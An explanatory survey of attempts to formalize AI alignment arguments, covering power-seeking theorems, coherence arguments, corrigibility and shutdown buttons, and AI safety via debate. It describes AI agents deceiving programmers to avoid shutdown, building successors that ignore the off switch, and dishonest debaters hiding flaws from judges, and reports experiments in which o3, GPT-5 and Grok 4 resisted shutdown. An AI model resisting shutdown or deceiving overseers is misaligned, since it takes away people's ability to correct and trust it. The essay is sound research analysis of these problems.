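Turner and colleagues use a graph to show that optimal policies don't seek power by definition. The graph reappears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3, but if the rewards are random, northeast is optimal with probability 2/3. Power measures how well the agent would do on average, which can differ from how often a move is best. The theorems therefore require a symmetry like the one between OFF and A, in which one branch of the graph contains a copy of the other.

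The shutdown result also assumes a patient agent. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare OFF only with A and shut down in three of the six cases.

Another premise is that the agent's policy is optimal. A program can meet this premise for any finite process with known rules by computing an optimal policy, but learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest defining power instead by the best policy the agent knows about.

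The most important premise is that every reassignment of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, since AI designers try to specify good ones, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. They caution that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

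### How much power-seeking does a catastrophe require?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish what a prediction of catastrophe needs. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
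- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Reaching the third claim requires showing that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

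The usual informal defense is that people will build misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents will seize power. Thorstad observes that an agent that values green tea slightly too much is already misaligned, so the defense needs a far more severe kind of misalignment. Its supporters point to training failures, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, so that where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect all living humans with tumors for research.

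That exchange is weak evidence about behavior, since a model may give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it pursues a goal with real tools. It better supports the narrower point that a capable system need not take a badly worded instruction literally.

Thorstad's objection to the theorems is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why humans couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an agent would try. Power in Turner's sense doesn't imply a threat either, because an agent might want to be in the best position to save the whales.

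Thorstad also objects to the counting argument. Suppose we replace OFF with Dreamland, a network of 100 connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. There are now 102 states where it could settle, and a Dreamland state has the highest reward in 100 out of every 102 reassignments. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions favor going to Dreamland, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by offering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument, because we could then no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. The theorems assume that any two states, however similar, could just as well have had each other's rewards.

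His last objection is that swapping an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create more reassignments that favor crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, whether an AI system could easily have ended up with power-seeking goals depends on how people train it, and Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

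### Three strengths of convergence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Thorstad's earlier work on the theorems and to *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow found that even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent toward some kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance. But he doubted that these biases include a dangerous pursuit of power. For example, a world without humans might offer an agent fewer options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

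Tarsney uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. At each position in a tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over the outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. A ranking of positions in the tree is weakly convergent if this agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

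He tries four definitions of what it means for one position to give more power than another:

| The more powerful position's lotteries... | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | Strict |
| go beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| include all of the other's, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| go beyond the other's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

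Survival fits the first definition, because a dead agent is left with a single lottery, which a living agent could usually match by doing nothing. Resources such as money or computing power come closer to the second, because they help with almost any goal. Under the second definition, the agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance to gain power.

Tarsney then proves that no convergent ranking can compare every pair of positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so its expected utility is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please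 might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from.

Tarsney concedes that his results may predict little about agents in a world like ours, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and nobody can hope for complete control. The results predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximizers would have reason to seek such power unless seeking it meant giving up a great deal or their prospects without it were already very good.

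Tarsney defends a version of Goal Pursuit for agents with random goals, while Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so both can be right. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, if several people order a pizza together and each would defer to any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents who want different things and won't defer are more likely to compete for power, but his theorems don't cover when one would disempower the others.

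### Money pumps

Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, though he is skeptical of the usual argument that sufficiently capable agents must do so. Omohundro had relied on a theorem for that claim in a talk to AI researchers, which he posted as *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009). He described a chess program that also has to play checkers and must decide how to weigh the two games. His solution was to give it a utility function, and he cited the expected utility theorem as a result about how "any agent must behave".

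The argument usually begins with a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple, an orange to a pear, and an apple to an orange, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays a cent for the pear, another for the orange, and a third to get the apple back. It is now three cents poorer with nothing gained, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, since it would have been better off keeping the apple.

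This example assumes that the agent doesn't enjoy trading fruit. If it did, the trades might be worth the three cents. Defenders of the argument therefore judge strategies only by their final outcomes, because an agent with arbitrary preferences about the steps in between could justify any behavior.

AI safety researchers have drawn a general argument from such examples, and Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that the theorems it relies on don't exist. These theorems are supposed to show that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The researchers argue that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies, and so will be representable as expected utility maximizers.

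### What the utility theorem proves

The most cited theorem is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, such as lotteries over trips to Paris, Rome and a remote village. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proved it in the proof-checking language Lean, so readers can see what each axiom contributes.

- Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one of them as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Together they guarantee a best and a worst trip, here Paris and the village.
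- Continuity ensures that some gamble between Paris and the village is exactly as good as Rome. If the gamble gives Paris a 70% chance, then Rome has a utility of 0.7, on a scale where Paris is 1 and the village 0.
- Independence requires that if the agent prefers p to q, it still does after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. This makes the figure of 0.7 unique. It also allows the agent to replace Rome with the equivalent gamble wherever Rome appears. A 50% chance of Rome and a 50% chance of the village is then as good as a 35% chance of Paris, so its utility is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is its expected utility.

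The Lean version also has a hidden premise. Li's continuity axiom requires that, for any lotteries where p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q. If q is p itself, some mixture of p and r must be better than p, but independence makes every such mixture worse than p. An agent can therefore satisfy all of Li's axioms only if it is indifferent between everything, so the proof is valid but covers only agents with no strict preferences. The usual version of the axiom avoids this problem by applying only when q is strictly between p and r.

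The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It doesn't imply that an agent who violates one of these axioms will lose anything. The fruit trader example shows how violating transitivity can lead to losses, but that argument is separate from the theorem, and completeness needs its own argument.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Suppose an agent prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one, but has no preference between a guitar and either bicycle. She is not indifferent, because if she thought the guitar exactly as good as the plain bicycle, she would have to prefer the bicycle with the bell to the guitar. Her preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

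A trader could try to exploit her. She starts with the better bicycle and agrees to swap it for the guitar, since she doesn't prefer either. She then swaps the guitar for the plain bicycle for the same reason, and ends up with something worse than she started with. But she can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. Under that rule she declines the second swap and keeps the guitar. Her preferences are as incomplete as before, but the trader can no longer exploit her this way. The rule does require her to remember her earlier choices, which an expected utility maximizer can ignore.

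Some defenders of the coherence argument reply that capable agents would fill such gaps themselves. They picture the agent as a committee whose members have complete preferences and can each veto a swap. Suppose one member ranks the guitar above both bicycles and another ranks it below both. The committee has the plain bicycle and could swap it for the guitar, and then the guitar for the bicycle with the bell. The second member vetoes the first swap, so they keep the plain bicycle, although both prefer the one with the bell. Both would therefore gain from committing in advance to both swaps. The defenders expect such commitments to make the agent's preferences complete.

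Thornley agrees that an agent with this veto rule follows dominated strategies. But he objects that the rule is shortsighted and that agents with incomplete preferences can use other rules. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the sequence could make both swaps without deciding how the guitar compares with a bicycle.

Thornley accepts that some theorems bear on how coherent an agent is, and objects only to the claim that they show incoherent agents to be exploitable. Economists have also proved versions of the utility theorem without assuming completeness or transitivity. One critic challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem foolish, and he answered that he was working on it. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that people have such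 preferences all the time. They argue for revising decision theory so that it provides guidance for such people instead of classifying them as irrational.

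## Do proposals for correctable or honest AI assume abilities nobody can specify?

Researchers who want AI systems that people can switch off have found gaps in an agent's preferences useful. Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal will want to keep running, so a natural response is to build one that doesn't care whether anyone presses its off switch. Another proposal aims for honesty by having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The honest one should win because lies are harder to defend. Both ideas sound simple in English, and researchers have turned both into theorems.

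### Five requirements for an off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which is their possibly flawed first attempt to describe what they want. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five requirements:

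1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause a press.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The agent takes an action, learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent runs a factory, and U_N counts the cars it makes. If it works normally, it will make 100 cars, but there is a 20% chance that the programmers will press the button first. If it takes time to deceive them, it will make only 90 cars, but nobody will press the button. Let c be the utility of shutting down after a press. Working normally is then worth

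0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × c = 80 + 0.2c

and deceiving the programmers is worth 90, so the agent will deceive them if c is less than 50. If c is much more than 100, the agent has the opposite incentive. Soares and colleagues warn that it might do deliberate harm to get the programmers to press the button.

Setting c to 100 removes both incentives, but only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If it found a way to double production, it would again have a reason to prevent the button press. Penalties for deception don't help much either, because the agent would look for ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

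### The correction term

Their main proposal adapts a technique of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference. It recalculates the agent's compensation for each possible first action a:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, so that it can't gain from a press.

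Suppose U_S is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent works normally, f is 100 − 1 = 99, so a press is worth 1 + 99 = 100, the same as no press. Deceiving the programmers is worth 90 either way, so the agent works normally. After a press, it can no longer change the 99. Shutting down gives it 100 and carrying on gives it 99, so it shuts down.

This achieves much of what the informal proposal described, but it has a side effect. For any first action a, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a], so until the agent learns about the button, it behaves exactly like one that maximizes U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

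Such an agent has no reason to prepare for a button press. Suppose it is writing software to control the factory's heavy machinery. Making the software obey the button would take enough time that the factory would make one fewer car. If the software ignores the button, U_S will be −1,000 after a press, because the machinery will keep running.

| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
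| Obedient software | 99 | 1 + 98 = 99 |
| Disobedient software | 100 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The agent would write the disobedient software even if the penalty were a million, because f always offsets it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any utility, however little, to make its successors obey. They see a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements, since it isn't clear how much U_N an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behavior.

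*Human Control* (2023) identifies conditions under which utility indifference does produce an obedient agent. The person must stay vigilant, and must still be able to shut down the agent and any subagents, regardless of what the agent has already done. The second condition assumes much of what the fourth requirement was supposed to ensure.

### A hypothetical about the button

To calculate f, the agent needs to know what it would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. The formula estimates this by conditioning on the button not being pressed, much as an evidential decision theorist would. Soares and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, then the button stays unpressed only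 when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives the agent 10 however the coin lands. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem and leave the details to future work. Pearl's do operator is enough to handle the coin example. If we hold the button unpressed and change nothing else, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm is worth no more than watching.

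Real programmers are harder to model. They might press the button because they have seen the agent do something alarming. If they hadn't pressed it, they might have missed this behavior, or seen it and not minded. These alternatives could lead to different futures and so to different compensation. The formula also fails for any action that makes a press certain, because it then conditions on the button not being pressed, which has probability zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that compensates the agent with whatever utility it would expect once it reached the state where somebody can press the button. That agent may still have reason to avoid reaching the state.

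"Shut down" also lacks a specified procedure. Soares and colleagues take the shutdown utility function U_S as given, but they admit that it is hard to specify for a capable agent. If the agent is putting up a building, stopping all its machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to run for days.

### Other routes to an off switch

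An agent might also accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot knows that its estimate of utility may be wrong, which gives it a reason to let a person switch it off. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on this kind of uncertainty. An agent programmed to maximize people's internal satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

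*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly argues that the off-switch result requires an agent already trying to maximize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build. Its own method can modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates. The method is meant to satisfy the first, second, third and fifth requirements, with an extension for the fourth.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still assumes that the machine is trying to satisfy human preferences. It pairs every act with an instruction to shut down or not, and the person communicates both her preferences and her command. One of its conditions is that her preferences about acts and about shutdown don't depend on each other. But people usually want to switch a machine off because of what it is doing, so this condition may exclude the cases that matter most.

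*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down, rather than one that is indifferent to shutdown. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues warned that such agents would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, a danger the paper argues is not so serious.

### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley, who disputed the coherence theorems, has also proved a theorem about shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its six assumptions. Five are familiar conditions on preference and planning, including backward induction, which Binmore had questioned. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent or cause a button press whenever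 it prefers the outcome it expects from doing so.

This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way. Thornley therefore proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making 100 cars in a week to 90 in a week, but have no preference between either of these and making 500 in a month.

According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Training rewarded them for making all possible game lengths equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as possible given the length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

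Thorstad objects that such agents can perform badly. Suppose a game lasts two steps, long enough to collect one coin, but pressing the button extends it to five steps, long enough to collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. The trained agent ideally presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the trained agent would still press the button half the time, averaging 50.5. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion.

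Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that doesn't try to postpone its shutdown must give up what it could have done by running longer. But an agent that delays its shutdown half the time doesn't quite match the proposal as described in English.

Thorstad also doubts that the sixth assumption holds in the cases people worry about. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent to disobeying. The theorem therefore relies on an unstated premise about what the agent values.

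Experiments with language models give this some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad discusses, gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept going in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. But shutdown in this test only interrupted math problems, so the results are little evidence of how an agent with more at stake would behave.

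### Why the honest debater should win

An off switch helps only if people can tell when to use it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ask how people could judge answers from AI systems that know much more than people do. They propose that two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who wins. For example, if the question is where to go on vacation, one system, Alice, might say Alaska and the other, Bob, might say Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a claim the judge can check, so she doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

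The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What such a judge can settle depends on the number of rounds:

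- With no debate, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. These form the class P.
- If one debater can offer evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes my check?". These form the class NP.
- If an opponent can answer with y, the question becomes "is there an x that passes my check whatever y the opponent gives?".
- If the number of rounds can grow polynomially too, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

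Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice must then divide her 11 between two smaller ranges, and Bob again picks one with a false count. After at most seven steps, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, which the judge can check herself.

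*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge in this idealized setting needs to look at only a logarithmic number of places in the debate.

### An error that neither side can find

Bob wins the debate about primes because he knows which range contains the lie. Irving and colleagues give their debaters unlimited computing power, so he can find that range by counting the primes. They stress that the result is only an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The proposal passes the test of whether one could write the program given unlimited computing power. But the prose claim was about which debater has the harder job, which depends on how much computation each one needs.

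In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They found what they call the obfuscated argument problem: a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano note that Irving and others had already worried that the best play might require too much computation. Their new finding was that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language, and that these looked much like honest ones.

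A debate about RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, illustrates the problem. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. He picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so she knows that one of the two claims is false. But to find out which one, she would need to know something about the factors, and RSA encryption is secure only because factors like these are hard to find.

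Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The person defending it picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting every assertion again in a similar way doubles their number but still leaves exactly one false. After 20 rounds there are over a million assertions, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

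The honest debater could say that the argument looks suspicious, but her opponent could say the same about the honest debater's own long arguments. One reader suggested that the two then debate whether the argument is of this deceptive type. But an expert's suspicion often comes from experience with many similar problems, and she may be unable to break it down into steps that a layperson can check.

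The prose assumed that a debater who can tell an argument is false can also tell which step is false. Without that ability, Barnes and Christiano conclude, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what they could have written out in full for a checker. This shrinks the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to the much smaller class MA.

### Writing out the whole argument

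Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and make debate work within it. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of the reasoning, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

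Human judges may disagree, so a second version lets the debaters state probabilities. For example, a debater reviewing studies on caffeine and learning might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in one of them. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the debater wins if roughly 75% of them find a serious flaw.

A dishonest debater could shift each of a thousand probabilities by an amount too small to notice, and together these shifts might reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore limits how much the result can change when the individual judgments change slightly. If this limit, K, is 1, the "constant number" of judgments that the published protocol requests after an objection is about 20 million, although the constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible.

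The debaters also have to predict human judgments accurately. The most important restriction is that somebody must be able to write out the complete argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Estimating instead of locating

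*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to exploring only a small part of the argument, but no longer requires the honest critic to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

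Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't do better than pick one at random, and it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims, his next estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob is, so she gains very little.

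This makes it hard for an honest Alice to defend a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. His estimate for each step is then off by only one percentage point, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol's guarantee that Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The 100-step proof has a ρ of 100. If the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did, ρ is only 4.

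Alice must also be able to answer every sub-question in her argument correctly. If she can't, or if every argument she can find is unstable, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. They suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to proof checkers such as Lean.

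The guarantee that Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice applies on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy, but it doesn't require stability. The bound on the size of Bob's program includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

The proof constructs an honest Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. But nobody can run it, because it needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds him. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

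### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this Bob with one that a programmer can write. Alice states her sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and if it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

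Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those errors without knowing anything about the papers. If she had claimed only 50, a single error could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

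With ρ equal to 4 and five levels of sub-claims, Bob catches a false claim in at least one debate in 1,024. Being confident of the answer therefore takes thousands of debates, but the alternative is to check about 9.5 billion sub-claims. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. As before, an honest Alice must find a stable argument and know the answers to its parts.

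These results concern strategies that debaters could follow, but real systems would have to learn those strategies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a proposed safety case for debate needs further assumptions about training convergence, adequate exploration, and obfuscated arguments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing advanced AI should treat learning as central.

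A cleverer protocol alone won't solve the problem with sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if a protocol can use human judgment only by asking questions, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. Computer scientists have much stronger methods for checking a computation when they can see its inner workings. Using those methods here would require something like the source code of human judgment. Li and colleagues think that is implausible, but they leave open whether some other information about how people judge would help.

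## How often has informal plausibility misled the field?

The earlier sections cover about a dozen arguments that somebody tried to formalize, and the table counts how they came out. Each prose claim shares one row with any later versions of the same idea, so functional decision theory (FDT) is in the row for Dai's updateless theory. Attempted repairs, such as playing chicken with the universe, don't get their own rows. The outcome concerns only the capacity, but the table notes where the problem was a hidden premise instead. An asterisk means the people who made the claim pointed out the gap at the same time.

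| Claim | What it needed | Who stated the gap | Outcome now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who reason alike will cooperate (Rapoport, 1960s) | A way to base one's choice on how the other player reasons | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Narrower conditions |
| A predictor can foresee a choice that the agent has yet to make (Nozick, 1969) | One consistent model of both the forecast and the choice | Wolpert and Benford, 2010 | Supplied |
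| Perfectly rational players can predict each other (standard before 1987) | Players who can all work out what the others will do | Binmore, 1987 | Narrower conditions |
| An ideal learner considers every way the world might be (Hutter, 2000) | Hypotheses about worlds that contain the learner | Rob Bensinger, 2013 | Narrower conditions |
| Advanced AI systems will keep their goals when they rewrite themselves (Omohundro, 2007–08) | Full trust in a successor with the same proof system | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013 | Impossible as stated |
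| Advanced AI systems will seek power (Omohundro, 2007–08) | The ability to find the best plan | Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Supplied, with hidden premises |
| Capable agents will maximize expected utility (Omohundro, 2008) | The ability to rank options | Thornley, 2023 | Supplied, with a hidden premise |
| An agent can work out what would follow if its program gave another output (Dai, 2009) | Counterlogicals | Dai, 2009* | Not supplied |
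| An agent that proves what its actions lead to will choose well (by 2011) | Sensible proofs about actions it won't take | Benja Fallenstein, by 2012 | Narrower conditions |
| A machine can rank futures by how much diamond they contain (Soares, 2015) | A way to find carbon atoms in a learned world-model | Soares, 2015* | Not supplied |
| An agent can be indifferent to its off switch (Soares and colleagues, 2015) | A hypothetical about the button, and successors that obey | Soares and colleagues, 2015* | Narrower conditions |
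| An honest debater will beat a liar (Irving and colleagues, 2018) | The ability to find the false step in a false argument | Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Narrower conditions |

Of the twelve capacities, researchers have supplied three, and another six under narrower conditions. Two are still missing, and a theorem rules out the remaining one as stated.

A gap misleads readers less when the writer admits it, as Dai and Soares did from the start for the two capacities that are still missing. Dai said he was assuming his subroutine, and Soares invented the diamond machine to show what nobody could program. Nine claims came without such a warning. Three of them needed only capacities that a program can have, though two of those three relied on premises that readers may not have noticed. A reader who took the other six literally would have overestimated what agents could do.

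Some of these gaps took a long time to surface. Thirteen years passed between Hutter's formula and Bensinger's question about worlds that contain the learner, and fifteen between Omohundro's talk on expected utility and Thornley's objection. The problem with debate emerged after about two years, when Barnes and Christiano had people try it.

Two of the outcomes are debatable. The theorem about trust applies to an agent that requires proof, but Omohundro never mentioned that requirement, and weaker kinds of trust are possible. Counterlogicals have an exact definition for agents with reflective oracles, but it depends on a prior that nobody has shown to be correct. Moving both rows to "narrower conditions" would raise that category's total to eight.

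### Why the count is not a rate

The table does not show that prose arguments in this field go wrong half the time, because its cases come from papers, and people write papers about arguments that break in interesting ways. When a formalization goes smoothly, people soon stop seeing the capacity as an assumption. For example, many of the arguments above need an agent that knows its own source code, but nobody lists this as a case because Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own source code.

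The true rate isn't necessarily lower, though. Nobody has tried to formalize most alignment arguments, and some of those may have worse gaps than any in the table. The choice of examples can also make a problem look smaller than it is. In *Proof errors*, the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein points out that most of the examples in Wikipedia's list of failed mathematical proofs are old, which could give readers the impression that the problem has disappeared.

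### A list fixed in advance

One way to avoid picking cases by their outcome is to use a list written before the outcomes were known, such as the technical agenda Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in 2014. It poses fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one.

| Problem | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | A way to learn about a world that contains the learner | Narrower conditions: reflective oracles |
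| Ontology identification | A way to find what a goal refers to in a world-model | Not supplied |
| Theory of counterfactuals | A procedure that always finds the best available action | Not supplied |
| Logical counterfactuals | What a different output from one program would imply about others | Not supplied |
| Impossible possibilities | A way for a limited reasoner to approximate probabilities over complete logical theories | Supplied by logical induction |
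| Logical priors | Good starting probabilities for mathematical sentences | Supplied by logical induction |
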